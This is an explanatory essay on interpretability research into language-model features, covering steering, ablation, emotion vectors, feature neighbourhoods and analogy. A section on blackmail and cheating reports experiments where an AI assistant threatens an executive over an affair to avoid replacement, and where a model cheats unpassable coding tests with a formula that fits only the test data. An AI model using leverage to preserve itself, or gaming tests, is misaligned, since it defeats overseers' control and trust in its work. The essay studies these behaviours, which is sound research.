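This shows that the feature can change behaviour, but it is weak evidence that the feature's name is right. The model became candid, whereas a feature for inner conflict might be expected to make it waver. Clamping a different feature, for openness and honesty, also produced a truthful answer. The inner conflict feature was already active when the model gave its untruthful answer, so its ordinary level was not enough to prevent this. Setting the feature to zero might have shown what effect it had on that answer.

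All of these are single examples, so they show what clamping can do without showing how often it works.

### Choosing which features to inspect

Attribution and ablation are most useful when a prompt has a clear answer and researchers want to know which features produced it. For the prompt "John says, 'I want to be alone right now.' John feels", both methods rank the features for wanting solitude and for sadness highest, above the very active features for the words "be" and "alone".

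Of the two influential features, the solitude feature was active from the word "alone" onwards, and the sadness feature was active on "John feels". Templeton and colleagues conclude that the model has partly predicted John's feeling by the middle layer, but that later layers still use what he said. Both features come from the same layer, so removing one cannot change the other's activation at that layer. The solitude feature must therefore affect the answer through later layers, in addition to anything it contributed to the sadness feature earlier.

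To complete a second prompt, "Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is", the model has to get from the player to his team or city, then to California, then to Sacramento. The five features whose ablation most reduced "Sacramento" relative to "Albany" stood for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. Someone who looked only at the most active features would probably have missed several of these, because the Lakers feature was the 70th most active on the prompt and the California feature the 97th.

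| How features were ranked | Of the top ten, how many were in the top ten by ablation |
|---|---|
| by activation | 3 |
| by attribution | 8 |

Over this prompt and the one about John, the correlation with ablation was about 0.81 for attribution but only 0.12 for activation.

Templeton and colleagues checked whether these features simply respond to basketball players from California. They changed the question to ask for the biggest rival of Bryant's team (Boston). The features for Kobe Bryant and the Lakers still had the most effect, but those for California and Los Angeles now had little. We would expect this if the model uses the features to answer, because only the original question depends on the state.

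They call the Bryant prompt "somewhat cherry-picked". With some other comparison words, the top features related to trivia questions or places in general. On some other prompts, they found only features for the input's wording or the output, perhaps because the important steps happened before or after the middle layer.

A suitable prompt for inner conflict might be "Twice she had packed her suitcase, and twice she had unpacked it. Asked if she was leaving, she", which could continue with "hesitated" or "nodded". The researcher would rank features by their attribution for "hesitated" relative to "nodded", ablate the highest-ranked ones, and repeat the procedure on a version in which the woman packs only once. A feature for inner conflict should have much less effect in that version.

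### Steering with emotion vectors

The 2026 experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5 are more systematic and measure rates. Sofroniew and colleagues added an emotion vector to the residual stream and expressed its strength as a fraction of the average activation length at that layer, so a vector with strength 0.5 is half that length.

Their vectors came from 1,200 stories per emotion, and the number of examples may affect whether steering works. In seven cases where clamping a feature steered Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues also tried vectors made from only one or two examples of the concept. These vectors worked in two cases and failed in five. A failed steering experiment may therefore mean that the direction was badly estimated.

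Sofroniew and colleagues first tested how the vectors affect simple continuations. After "He feels", each vector made its own emotion word more likely and the others less likely. When the user asked "What just happened?", steering did not make the model describe events from the stories, as it might have if the vectors carried the stories' content.

They then tested whether the vectors affect the model's preferences. They wrote 64 activities and had the model choose between every pair in both orders, for a total of 4,032 comparisons. They used the results to calculate an Elo rating for each activity, as in chess. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2465, "format data into tables and spreadsheets" 1374, and "help someone defraud elderly people of their savings" 583.

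The activities' ratings correlated with how active the vectors were on their descriptions, at 0.71 for "blissful" and −0.74 for "hostile". To test whether the vectors also influence the model's choices, the researchers steered the tokens describing half the activities, at a strength of 0.5, and left the other half alone. Steering with "blissful" raised the ratings of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity previously rated equal to another would now win about 77% of their comparisons when steered with "blissful" and 15% when steered with "hostile".

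They repeated this with 35 emotion vectors. For each vector, they measured the correlation between its activity and the ratings, and the average change in rating when they steered with it. The two measurements were strongly correlated across the vectors (r = 0.85), so where a vector was active predicted the effect of steering with it quite well.

This doesn't show that each vector has its own effect. Pleasantness, the most obvious difference between emotions, accounted for much of the pattern. Across emotions, it had a correlation of 0.76 with the link between a vector's activity and preference. The "blissful" vector might raise ratings only because it points in a generally positive direction, in which case many other positive vectors would work equally well.

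The results for different layers support the distinction between information researchers can read and information the model uses. The vectors correlated with the ratings about equally well at every layer, but steering had a strong effect only in the middle layers. Someone who chose a layer by how well its vector predicted preferences could easily have chosen one where steering with it had almost no effect.

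### Blackmail and cheating on tests

Sofroniew and colleagues also steered the model in situations where it sometimes behaves badly. In one, the model plays an email assistant that learns that it is about to be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. They used an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 because the final version recognised the scenario as a test so often that it never blackmailed the executive.

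In the other, the model has to write code that passes a set of tests, but no honest solution can pass them all. One task asks for a function that adds up a list of numbers faster than Python can. The lists in the tests happen to be evenly spaced, so the model can cheat with a formula that gives wrong answers on other lists. Steering at a strength of 0.05 had these effects:

| Steering | Blackmail | Cheating on the list task |
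|---|---|---|
| none | 22% | 30% |
| towards "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |
| away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| towards "calm" | 0% | 0% |

Across seven such coding tasks, the rate of cheating rose from about 5% to about 70% as "desperate" went from −0.1 to +0.1. The rate fell from about 65% to about 10% as "calm" increased over the same range.

Opposite changes had opposite effects, which would not be explained by a large disturbance simply making the model behave badly. Steering towards "happy" and towards "sad" both reduced the rate of blackmail, so pleasantness can't explain those results either. These experiments are therefore better evidence that the vectors are named correctly than the experiment on preferences is.

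Steering experiments also help address the worry that a feature merely promotes words associated with its concept. On the list task, steering the model towards "desperate" made it cheat more often, but the transcripts showed no clear signs of desperation. Steering away from "calm" did leave traces in the text, such as words in capitals and the model asking whether it was supposed to "CHEAT".

Researchers need to check what a rate counts, because a lower rate of one harmful behavior may not mean that the model behaves better. Steering towards "angry" increased blackmail up to a strength of about 0.025, after which the rate fell. At 0.1, steering led the model to tell the whole company about the affair, which left it with nothing to threaten the executive with. The strongest steering away from "calm" often had the same result.

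### When steering goes beyond the normal range

Steering can push a feature to levels it never reaches normally, and later layers may respond in ways they otherwise wouldn't. Templeton and colleagues usually had to clamp a feature above its highest observed activation, or below zero, to get an interesting result. They suspect this is because related features are normally active together, and their experiments changed only one. At 100 times the highest observed activation, the model typically produced nonsense, such as the same token repeated over and over.

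The experiment on preferences has a similar problem. Sofroniew and colleagues asked the model to describe what it is like to help defraud elderly people, while steering the description of the activity towards "blissful". At a strength of 0.1 it still refused. At 0.3 it called the fraud "a delightful and heartwarming activity", and at 0.5 it wrote about making someone's day brighter and didn't mention fraud. The change of 212 points also came from steering at 0.5, so the model may sometimes have been choosing an activity it could no longer properly identify.

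Without steering, the values for "blissful" ranged from −0.019 to 0.038 across the 64 activities, a range of 0.057. If these are cosine similarities, which the paper uses in similar comparisons, then steering at 0.5 moved the activations almost nine times as far as that range. The strength of 0.05 in the table above is about the same size as the range, which makes the results on blackmail and cheating more relevant to the model's normal behaviour. However, the researchers steered throughout the scenario, while an emotion normally comes and goes.

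They also wrote six versions of the blackmail scenario and ran each 50 times without steering. The "desperate" vector was generally more active, and the "calm" vector less active, on the versions that led to more blackmail. A correlation over six versions would be weak evidence by itself, but it suggests that natural differences in the vectors' activity are related to blackmail in the same direction as the changes made by steering. Studies of abstract features should ideally report both steering results and correlations from the unsteered model.

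### Whether interpretable features steer better

In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether features with clear meanings are good for steering. They used 90 sparse autoencoders, trained on three models with between 2 and 9 billion parameters. The autoencoders had five different designs and six levels of sparsity, and each had about 16,000 features.

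They measured interpretability with the usual automatic score, based on feature descriptions. To measure steering, they increased the feature while the model answered ordinary requests, and had a language model rate each answer from 0 to 2 on three things: whether the concept appeared ($C$), whether the answer followed the instructions ($I$) and whether it was fluent ($F$). The steering score is the harmonic mean:

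$$S = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{C} + \frac{1}{I} + \frac{1}{F}}$$

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, but a zero on any of the three makes the score zero. A feature therefore can't score well if it makes the model repeat the concept and ignore the request.

They compared the autoencoders in pairs and calculated Kendall's tau, which is 1 if the more interpretable autoencoder always steers better, −1 if it always steers worse, and 0 if there is no relation. Tau was about 0.30, so, ignoring ties, the more interpretable autoencoder also steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The relation was strongest for the autoencoders with the fewest active features (about 50 per token), where tau was 0.54. At 520 and 820 features per token, tau was slightly negative, but there were only 15 autoencoders at each level, so those two values could easily be due to chance.

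Many features may have little effect on the output, whatever their descriptions, so Wang, Hu and colleagues looked for a way to find the ones with a larger effect. They raised one feature at a time and measured how much this concentrated or spread out the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. Choosing the features that caused the largest change in either direction improved steering scores by about 53% on average over the best existing selection method. Among these features, interpretability was no longer related to steering scores.

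These comparisons show that a high interpretability score is a poor substitute for a steering experiment. They are between whole autoencoders, though, so they don't show whether a well-described feature is better for steering than a badly described one from the same dictionary. The interpretability score depends entirely on which texts activate the feature. A feature that becomes active after the word "wait" and one that makes the model write "wait" could therefore have similar descriptions and very different effects. The steering score is also limited, because it is higher for features that make their concept appear in the text. The "desperate" vector would have scored badly on the list task, where it changed the model's behaviour without any visible emotion.

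### Features whose effect depends on the prompt

A feature may also have a strong effect that is different in every prompt. Earlier work found that features with clear descriptions can have weak or unexpected effects, and that steering sometimes has the opposite of the intended effect. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes features by their effects on the output.

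They took a feature of Gemma 2 2B, found many prompts on which it was active, removed it from each, and recorded how the logits of the possible next tokens changed:

$$\Delta^{(c)} = z(\text{feature removed}) - z(\text{feature kept})$$

Here $c$ is the prompt. They used the autoencoder's reconstruction in both runs, so its errors could not have caused the difference. Each prompt gives one vector of changes. If the feature always promotes the same words, these vectors all point the same way. Otherwise, they may spread over a few directions or scatter with no simple pattern.

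Hoang and colleagues tested three types of autoencoder, and in all of them few features had effects along a single direction. To explain why, they distinguish value-like features from pointer-like ones, terms borrowed from programming. A value-like feature carries a fixed piece of information, such as the country a city is in. A pointer-like feature supports an operation on whatever the prompt contains, such as finding an earlier occurrence of a random sequence of words and copying the word that followed it.

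Value-like features were found using questions about cities and countries, and pointer-like ones using tasks that involved copying, applying made-up rules and matching words to labels. A fourth task, translating words after a few examples, combined both roles, because the prompt specifies the operation but the model has to know the vocabulary. The two methods selected entirely separate sets of features. The effects of the value-like features more often fitted into a few directions, though usually more than one. The effects of the pointer-like features were mostly scattered, as expected if the right output changes with every prompt.

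A feature for "opposite of" would probably be pointer-like, since it should promote "dirty" after "clean" and "short" after "tall". Researchers who looked for a fixed set of words that it promotes could wrongly conclude that it does nothing. Suppose removing it lowers the logit of the correct answer by 2 in each of 100 prompts, all with different answers, and changes nothing else. Averaged over the prompts, the logit of each answer falls by only 0.02. Researchers would see the full drop of 2 only if they measured the logit of each prompt's own correct answer.

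## What the features near it show: the case of inner conflict

Anthropic based its suggestion about analogy on a map of the features closest to the one for inner conflict, and on the observation that their meanings are related, rather than on steering or ablation. To judge the suggestion, we need to know what puts two features close together, and whether closeness could help a model make an analogy.

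### How researchers map a feature's neighbours

Anthropic described the distance between features loosely, in terms of which neurons appear in their activation patterns. In the full paper, Templeton and colleagues measured it by the cosine similarity between the features' decoder directions. All three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet rebuild activations from the same layer, so a neighbourhood can include features from all of them. Some neighbours may therefore be narrower versions of the same feature, produced by feature splitting.

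Similar lists exist for open models. For example, Neuronpedia's page for a Llama 3.1 8B feature labelled "terms related to legal disputes and conflict" has a section for the features with the highest cosine similarity to it.

A moderate similarity can be well above chance and still mean little. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) compares two dictionaries for GPT-2, with 768 and 1,536 features. One feature in the larger dictionary had a similarity of no more than about 0.3 to any feature in the smaller one. The smaller autoencoder was also much worse at reconstructing activations when that feature was active, so it had apparently not learned the concept at all.

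Long lists of similarities are hard to take in, so researchers often draw a flat map of the features with a method called UMAP. It is designed to keep each feature's nearest neighbours nearby, but it can't preserve every distance. For example, four mutually perpendicular directions are all equally far apart, while at most three points on a flat page can be, so the map has to place some of the four closer together than others. Points that almost touch on the map usually represent similar features, but the width of the gap between two groups is a much less reliable measure of how different they are.

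Chen, Peterson and Griffiths (2017) had the same problem in *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy* when they reduced word vectors from 300 dimensions to two. Some relations between words formed neat patterns, but many formed none. They warned that the reduction had lost information, and then tested the full vectors against human judgements.

### Inner conflict, immunology and the Golden Gate Bridge

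The neighbourhood of the inner conflict feature has regions with different themes. One region concerns balancing tradeoffs, and the region next to it concerns opposing principles and legal conflict. A third, relatively distant from both, concerns emotional struggle, reluctance and guilt. In its caption for the map, Anthropic lists "clusters" for tradeoffs, romantic struggles, conflicting allegiances and catch-22s, but Templeton and colleagues say that the neighbourhood does not separate cleanly into clusters. They give no similarity values for the regions, and a flat map preserves distances between regions least well.

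The division, if it is real, is mainly by subject. A judge who must choose between two legal principles and a son who must choose between his career and his sick father are in similar positions, yet the features for these two cases would lie in different regions. A good analogy often crosses this kind of boundary. Both regions are near the inner conflict feature, so the model might still get from one to the other through it.

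The neighbourhood of a feature for immunology has clearer groups. One covers people with weakened immune systems and the diseases that cause this. From there, the map continues in one direction to specific diseases such as colds and flu, then to immune responses, and then to the organs involved. In another direction, it continues to microscopic parts of the immune system, such as immunoglobulins, and then to techniques such as vaccination. A group for immunity in legal and social contexts is at the bottom, well away from the rest.

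This last group looks the most like a metaphor, and historically it is one, since the medical term comes from a Latin legal word for exemption from public duties. A simpler explanation is that the legal and medical features may have overlapping directions just because both respond partly to the words "immune" and "immunity". A researcher could test this with "the ambassador could not be prosecuted", which describes legal immunity without naming it. If the legal feature is active on that sentence and remains close to the medical features after the researcher removes whatever direction represents the word, then the shared word does not fully explain the link.

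Surface cues can make features similar. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025) compares the features most active on mathematical reasoning in Gemma 2 models. Most pairs had low similarity, but one pair had high similarity, and "The" was among the words that most activated both of its features.

The Golden Gate Bridge feature shows another way in which closeness differs from likeness. Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic found that its neighbours included features for Alcatraz, the Golden State Warriors, the 1906 earthquake and Alfred Hitchcock's film *Vertigo*. People mention these things along with San Francisco, but none of them is much like a bridge. Someone who asks for Sydney's equivalent of the Golden Gate Bridge wants the Harbour Bridge, which has the same role in a different city. The researchers also found features for tourist attractions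 elsewhere, such as the Isle of Skye, but these were further away than the local ones.

### What closeness reflects

Features with similar directions tend to be active at the same time. In the two GPT-2 dictionaries, among pairs of features whose directions had a cosine similarity above 0.5, that similarity accounted for 87% of the variation in how alike their activations were.

Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, found a similar pattern across a dictionary of about 16,000 features for Gemma 2 2B. They ran 50,000 documents through the model and counted how often each pair of features was active within the same block of 256 tokens. They then grouped the features using only these counts. Features in the same group also tended to point in similar directions, far more than chance would predict. In one test, the agreement was 954 standard deviations above the result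 for shuffled groups. When they split the features into two groups, one was active mostly on code and mathematics and the other on English prose.

Many of the features near the one for inner conflict could be there because they are often active in the same passages. People in stories about breakups are often torn, for example, so the features for breakups and inner conflict will often be active together. The model could have learned to place these features close together without ever comparing a breakup with a catch-22.

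Anthropic's more modest claim was that the arrangement matches human ideas of similarity "at least somewhat". Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) tested something close to this in *Beyond a Bag of Features*. They used results from classic psychology experiments in which people rated how typical things are of a category, such as a robin being a more typical bird than a penguin. The researchers put each word into the sentence "This is a …", mostly using the very small model Gemma 3 270M, and recorded which features of a sparse autoencoder were active on the word. They then measured the overlap between the features for "bird" and those for each kind of bird.

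For most categories, the overlap had essentially no correlation with human ratings of typicality. The features also sorted words into the right categories no better than the model's ordinary activations did. But Bolik and colleagues measured which features were active together, not how close their directions were, and typicality is a finer distinction than the one Anthropic meant. A model could rank birds poorly by typicality and still place "breakup" closer to "inner conflict" than to "limestone".

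They also found that the overlap is unstable. Adding a compatible adjective to a noun made some of the noun's features inactive, to a degree that did not match people's sense of how much the concept had changed. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so the noun's features should have stayed active, with some added for the adjective.

Emotions give a more favourable result. Sofroniew and colleagues compared their 171 emotion vectors for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with one another. The vectors for fear and anxiety were close together, as were those for sadness and grief, while those for joy and sadness had a negative cosine similarity. When they divided the vectors into ten groups by similarity, one group contained joy, excitement and elation, and another contained anger, hostility and frustration.

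They then looked for the directions along which the vectors differed most. The first accounted for 26% of the variation and ran from fear and panic to joy and optimism. The second accounted for 15% and ran from serene states to intense ones. For the 45 emotions that people had rated in a study, positions along the first direction correlated with ratings of pleasantness at 0.81, and positions along the second correlated with ratings of intensity at 0.66. The overall arrangement of the vectors was fairly stable from the early-middle layers to the late ones.

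This is good evidence that the directions match human judgements about emotions, but not much evidence about how the model reasons. Sofroniew and colleagues call the result unsurprising, because they expect a simple embedding model might give a similar arrangement if applied to the same stories, or even just to the emotion words. They treat it as a check that the vectors are sensible.

### Why closeness cannot match the parts

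Suppose closeness did match human similarity perfectly. An invented example shows what would still be missing. Let three features have these directions, each of length 1:

| Feature | Direction |
|---|---|
| inner conflict | (1, 0, 0) |
| breakup | (0.6, 0.8, 0) |
| catch-22 | (0.6, 0, 0.8) |

The first number represents conflict, the second romance and the third bureaucracy. The breakup and catch-22 features each have a cosine similarity of 0.6 with inner conflict. Their similarity with each other is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, and all of it comes from their conflict components.

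The shared component could lead a model from a breakup to catch-22, which would help it retrieve a comparison but not map one situation onto the other. In the novel *Catch-22*, an airman can leave combat duty if he is insane, but asking to leave proves that he is sane. Someone who compares a relationship to this has to decide what in the relationship corresponds to the wish to leave and what corresponds to the rule that defeats it. The three directions would be the same if the roles were reversed, or if the breakup had no such rule and the comparison failed.

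As *Deconstructing Word Embeddings* (2019) explains, the researcher Peter Turney distinguishes attributional similarity, which holds between two words such as "dog" and "wolf", from relational similarity, which holds between two pairs of words such as "dog : bark" and "cat : meow". A map of neighbours measures only attributional similarity.

### Parallelograms in word vectors

An older idea does use geometry to represent relations. In 1973, the psychologists Rumelhart and Abrahamson treated animal names as points in a space and the relation between two animals as the difference between their points. To complete "A is to B as C is to …", one takes the step from A to B and applies it to C:

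$$D = C + (B - A)$$

The four points then form a parallelogram. C can be far from A, because only the steps within each pair have to match. According to Chen and colleagues, the idea made little progress for about forty years, until programs such as word2vec learned a vector for each word from the words around it in large collections of text.

The famous example is easy to reproduce with invented numbers. Let the three numbers stand for being a person, being female and being royal:

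- man = (1, 0, 0)
- woman = (1, 0.4, 0)
- king = (1, 0, 1)

Then king − man + woman = (1, 0.4, 1), which is where we would expect "queen" to be. Unlike closeness, this calculation depends on each word's role. If we swap "man" and "woman", the second number becomes −0.4 and the result is no longer "queen".

Real word vectors can form a parallelogram because of simple patterns in text, without anything we would call reasoning. *Analogies Explained* (2019) derives this result from word statistics. It holds approximately when "king" and "woman" together predict similar surrounding words to "man" and "queen" together. The derivation also gives the error, which is a sum of terms measuring how much the two pairs differ and how much the words within each pair depend on each other. In the paper's example, the total error is smallest for "queen".

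But the evidence is weaker than the example suggests. In the usual test, the program is not allowed to answer with any of the three words in the question. When Linzen (2016) removed this rule in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, the nearest word was the third word of the question in 93% of cases, so "man is to woman as king is to …" would typically produce "king". Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, also removed the rule, using another set of vectors, and accuracy fell from 74% to 21%.

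This can happen even when the step from "man" to "woman" is exactly right. We can add a fourth number to the invented vectors for everything peculiar to the word "queen", such as bees and a rock band, making "queen" (1, 0.4, 1, 0.8) and giving the other words a zero there. The calculation now gives (1, 0.4, 1, 0), whose cosine similarity is 0.88 with "queen" but 0.96 with "king", so it returns "king". *Analogies minus analogy test* (2020) makes the same point by splitting the score into parts, and concludes that the standard test measures regularities badly, which doesn't show that they are absent.

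Closeness alone can also produce correct answers. Linzen ignored the first pair and chose the word nearest to the third one. For plurals this was right 70% of the time, because the word nearest to a singular noun such as "banana" is often its plural. Even taking the step in the wrong direction gave 45%. On one set of vectors, the parallelogram method scored 60% over all fourteen kinds of question and the nearest word scored 24%, so the step does help. But a model that seems to complete analogies may partly be choosing nearby words. Any test of Anthropic's suggestion needs questions where the nearest word is wrong.

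The method also works better for some relations than for others. Chen and colleagues had people rate how similar the relations were in thousands of pairs of word pairs, then checked whether the steps between word vectors in word2vec and GloVe predicted the ratings. Comparing the directions of the steps worked best for relations such as "farmer : tractor" and failed completely for contrasts such as "old : young".

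The relation "opposite of" could hardly have worked as a single step between word vectors. If the step from "hot" to "cold" is $v$, the step from "cold" to "hot" is $-v$. Both pairs have the same relation, so their steps should be equal, which is possible only if $v$ is zero and the two words have the same vector. The same argument applies to any relation that works in both directions, including "synonym of" and "married to". A model that completes "hot → cold, big → small, clean →" must represent the relation in some other way.

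A deeper objection is that two pairs can each be analogous to a third without being analogous to each other. People rate "nurse : patient" and "mother : baby" as a good analogy because both involve care, and "mother : baby" and "frog : tadpole" as a good one because both involve a parent and its young. But they reject "nurse : patient" and "frog : tadpole". In twelve sets of this kind, the first two comparisons averaged about 5.4 out of 7 and the third 3.0. If each pair had one fixed step, two steps that were both very close to a third would have to be fairly close to each other. For example, if two of the cosine similarities were 0.9, the remaining one would have to be at least 0.62.

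The order of comparison matters too. People gave a rating of 4.8 when they saw "angry : smile" before "exhausted : run", and 2.4 when they saw the pairs in the reverse order. A distance is the same in both directions, so Chen and colleagues conclude that better word vectors can't solve the problem. The difficulty seems to be that a pair such as "mother : baby" has several relations, and the comparison determines which one counts.

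### A partial defence, and what it shows about closeness

Earlier work found that people's answers to analogy questions often follow simple similarity more than parallelograms, and critics counted this against the parallelogram theory. In *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*, Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) argue that the fault lies with people, who are perhaps just not very good at producing analogies. They gave 846 such questions to six language models and had people rate the models' answers and earlier human ones, without using the parallelogram to decide which were good.

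On average, five of the six models scored higher than people, by up to 0.18 points on a seven-point scale. This advantage disappeared when the comparison included only the most common answers, so it came mainly from the weak answers that some people gave. More importantly for Anthropic's suggestion, the models' advantage was larger on questions where their answers fitted the parallelogram better in GloVe vectors. Greater similarity between the third and fourth words was associated with a slightly smaller advantage.

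Similarity still predicted which answers people and models gave. When Liu and colleagues ranked a vocabulary of about 2.2 million words by similarity to the third word, 84% of human answers and 89% of the models' answers were in the top 0.1%. When the words were ranked by the parallelogram instead, the figures were 78% and 86%. Similarity seems to help with finding candidate answers, while the relation matters more to whether an answer is good. This fits the division between retrieving a case and mapping it, and suggests Anthropic's map might explain part of the retrieval.

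The models' activations showed little sign of the parallelogram. Liu and colleagues took word vectors from the residual streams of four open models and checked how well the parallelograms they formed predicted people's ratings. The standardized effect was between 0.03 and 0.09, compared with 0.19 for GloVe, and it was weaker still when the words appeared within the analogy. The models may produce good analogies by other means. They may also have parallelograms that a comparison of whole activations misses, because an activation contains much that has nothing to do with the relation.

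### Parallelograms among features

An autoencoder should help with that problem because it separates an activation into parts. Li and colleagues searched its features for parallelograms. They took the difference between every pair of decoder directions in Gemma 2 2B and grouped similar differences. If one direction stood for "capital of", the difference between the features for Austria and Vienna should have been in the same group as the difference between those for Switzerland and Bern. They also looked for trapezoids, in which the two differences are parallel but unequal in length.

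The paper's abstract reports that this structure exists among features, but the search for it "found mostly noise". To find out why, Li and colleagues examined the model's activations in an early layer instead of its features, using word pairs whose relations they already knew. The parallelograms were also poor, and the largest difference between the steps from one word to the other in each pair mainly reflected word length.

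An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose the first number in each step stands for "capital of" and the second for the change in the number of letters. Peru and Lima both have four letters, so the step between them is (1, 0). Bern has seven fewer letters than Switzerland, so that step is (1, −7). The cosine similarity of the two steps is only 0.14, although their first numbers are the same, and it would be 1 without the second number.

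Li and colleagues removed such distractions with linear discriminant analysis, which keeps the directions in which relations differ most from one another relative to the variation among pairs within each relation. The groups then became much tighter, and the country–capital pairs formed recognizable parallelograms and trapezoids.

This shows that irrelevant directions can hide a relation, but not that the features themselves form parallelograms, because Li and colleagues demonstrated the improvement on activations. The method also requires pairs already known to share a relation and looks for directions that keep those pairs together, so some tightening is bound to happen. A more demanding test would choose the directions using some country–capital pairs and check whether new pairs line up too. For inner conflict, it isn't clear what the pairs would be. "Wife : husband" and "soldier : country"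 might share the relation "torn about leaving", but only in particular stories, and a fixed direction for each word can't depend on the story. Finding features arranged in parallelograms also wouldn't show that a transformer performs this kind of addition when it works out an answer.

### Concepts that one direction cannot hold

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that many concepts lie on curved lines or surfaces, called manifolds, rather than along the single directions described so far. In Llama 3.1 8B, they found manifolds for temperatures, colours, ages and years, as well as the circle of weekdays that earlier researchers had found. The shapes also affect what the model writes. When the researchers gradually moved an activation from the typical position for Wednesday to the one for Thursday, the probabilities of the model's answers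 changed smoothly.

Curvature can be compatible with linear representation. A note in Anthropic's online journal, the Transformer Circuits Thread, argues that a feature with several dimensions can still count as linear if it combines with other features by addition and if lengthening its vector makes the feature more intense. The second condition strongly limits the feature's shape.

An autoencoder can represent a curved concept in two ways. A few features can span the space that contains the whole curve, just as two directions are enough to specify any point on a circle. Or many features can divide the curve between them, each covering a short stretch. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues trained five types of autoencoder and found a mixture of the two, with more features than the shape required and a lot of overlap. When the concept was calendar years, some features covered a decade, and others were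 active on every year with the same last digit.

Any map based on cosine similarity can place features far apart even though they belong to the same concept. If the features for the seven days of the week were spaced evenly around a circle, neighboring days would be about 51° apart. Monday and Tuesday would then have a similarity of 0.62, but Monday and Thursday would have one of −0.90.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues compared five ways of deciding which features belong together, using three features each for colours, weekdays and temperatures. Neither cosine similarity between decoder directions nor correlation between the features' activations separated the three concepts. Two measures of which features are active together gave the clearest separation. One was the probability that one feature is active when another is. The other also took account of features that consistently exclude each other,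 as Monday and Thursday features might. The test was small, with only nine features, and its result need not contradict Li and colleagues' finding that features active in the same documents have similar directions, because that finding concerned groups as broad as code and English prose.

Inner conflict might be a concept of this kind. It varies continuously, from weighing up two job offers to being unable to forgive oneself, and the nearby features in Claude 3 Sonnet covered adjacent themes without forming clean clusters. The autoencoder may have divided one curved concept between several features, or the features may stand for separate concepts that often come up together. To find out, researchers could write a series of passages that moves in small steps from practical dilemmas to anguish. If the features divide up one concept, each should weaken gradually along the series as the next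 strengthens, and moving the model's activation along the same path should change its continuation just as gradually.

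## How to tell whether a model represents a relation

The relation "opposite of" can't be a fixed step from one word vector to another, but a model could still represent it separately from the words it links. If it does, researchers should be able to replace either the relation or the word while keeping the other. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues did both in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, 2025).

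### The opposite of "small" in three languages

Researchers asked a model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, using an unfinished sentence with the same meaning in each language. To find the features behind the answer, they trained a transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but learns to reproduce what the model computes in the blocks that process each token separately. They then drew an attribution graph for each prompt, a diagram of how strongly the features influence one another and the output, and removed the parts that contributed little.

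The main features in all three graphs were those for smallness, those for antonyms, and those that track the language, such as one for an opening quotation mark in French. The groups that the researchers considered multilingual contained 27 features, 20 of which were active on all three prompts. Only 10 of the 27 remained in all three simplified graphs, so a feature active in every language may still contribute much more in one than in another.

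The researchers then replaced each ingredient in turn:

| Replaced | With | The model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| antonym features | synonym features from an English prompt | a synonym of "small", in the language of the prompt |
| features for smallness | features for heat from an English prompt | the opposite of "hot", in the language of the prompt |
| features for the prompt's language | features for another language | the opposite of "small", in the new language |

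Synonym features taken from an English prompt made the model produce a French synonym in the French prompt and a Chinese one in the Chinese prompt. Features that only promoted certain English words could not have done this. But the shared features for "large" promote the English word more directly than its equivalents in other languages, so English still has a privileged role in the model.

To change the relation, the researchers raised the synonym features to six times their activation in the English prompt. The answer switched at about four times that activation in all three languages. The usual caution about strong steering applies at both levels.

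The antonym and synonym features also show why closeness is a poor guide to what features do. They have opposite effects on the answer but don't point in opposite directions. The encoder weights of every antonym feature had a positive dot product with those of every synonym feature, and the lowest dot product between their decoder directions was only slightly negative.

One step was missing from the graphs. The antonym features seemed to turn "small" into "large" by changing which tokens the attention heads drew on, but the method took the heads' attention as given and could not explain it. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the method to cover this. A head decides how much to take from an earlier token by computing a score from the activations at the two tokens. Since each activation is roughly a sum of features,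 the score is roughly a sum over pairs of features:

$$s = h_{\text{now}}^\top W\, h_{\text{earlier}} \approx \sum_{i,j} f_i\, g_j \; d_i^\top W d_j$$

Here $W$ is a matrix of the head, and $f_i$ and $g_j$ are feature activations at the current and earlier tokens, respectively. The full sum also includes terms for offsets and for what the autoencoder misses. If one pair of features contributes most of the score, that pair explains why the head attends where it does.

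In the French prompt, a limited set of heads produced the change from "small" to "large". Kamath and colleagues found that "opposite" features at the current token and "adjective" features at the earlier token both contributed to these heads' scores. When they suppressed the "opposite" features, the model predicted *petit* or near-synonyms such as *faible* instead of *grand*. Suppressing the "adjective" features had a similar but smaller effect. A feature for "opposite of" can therefore change the answer by affecting what the heads retrieve, without promoting any fixed set of words.

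These are case studies of one model. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they present are the successes. Each graph also traces a single prompt rather than a general algorithm, as a 2025 review by Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and colleagues points out. All three prompts named the relation outright, in sentences of the same form. By contrast, the prompt "hot → cold, big → small, clean →" doesn't mention opposites, so the model has to work out the relation from the examples.

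### Function vectors

Two years earlier, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, had looked for the parts of a model that carry a relation learned from examples. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on many prompts that illustrate the relation, and average each attention head's output at the last token. Call the average for head $j$ $\bar{a}_j$.
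2. Shuffle the answers in the examples, so that "hot" might be followed by "small". The examples no longer show the relation, and the model is less likely to answer "dirty" after "clean".
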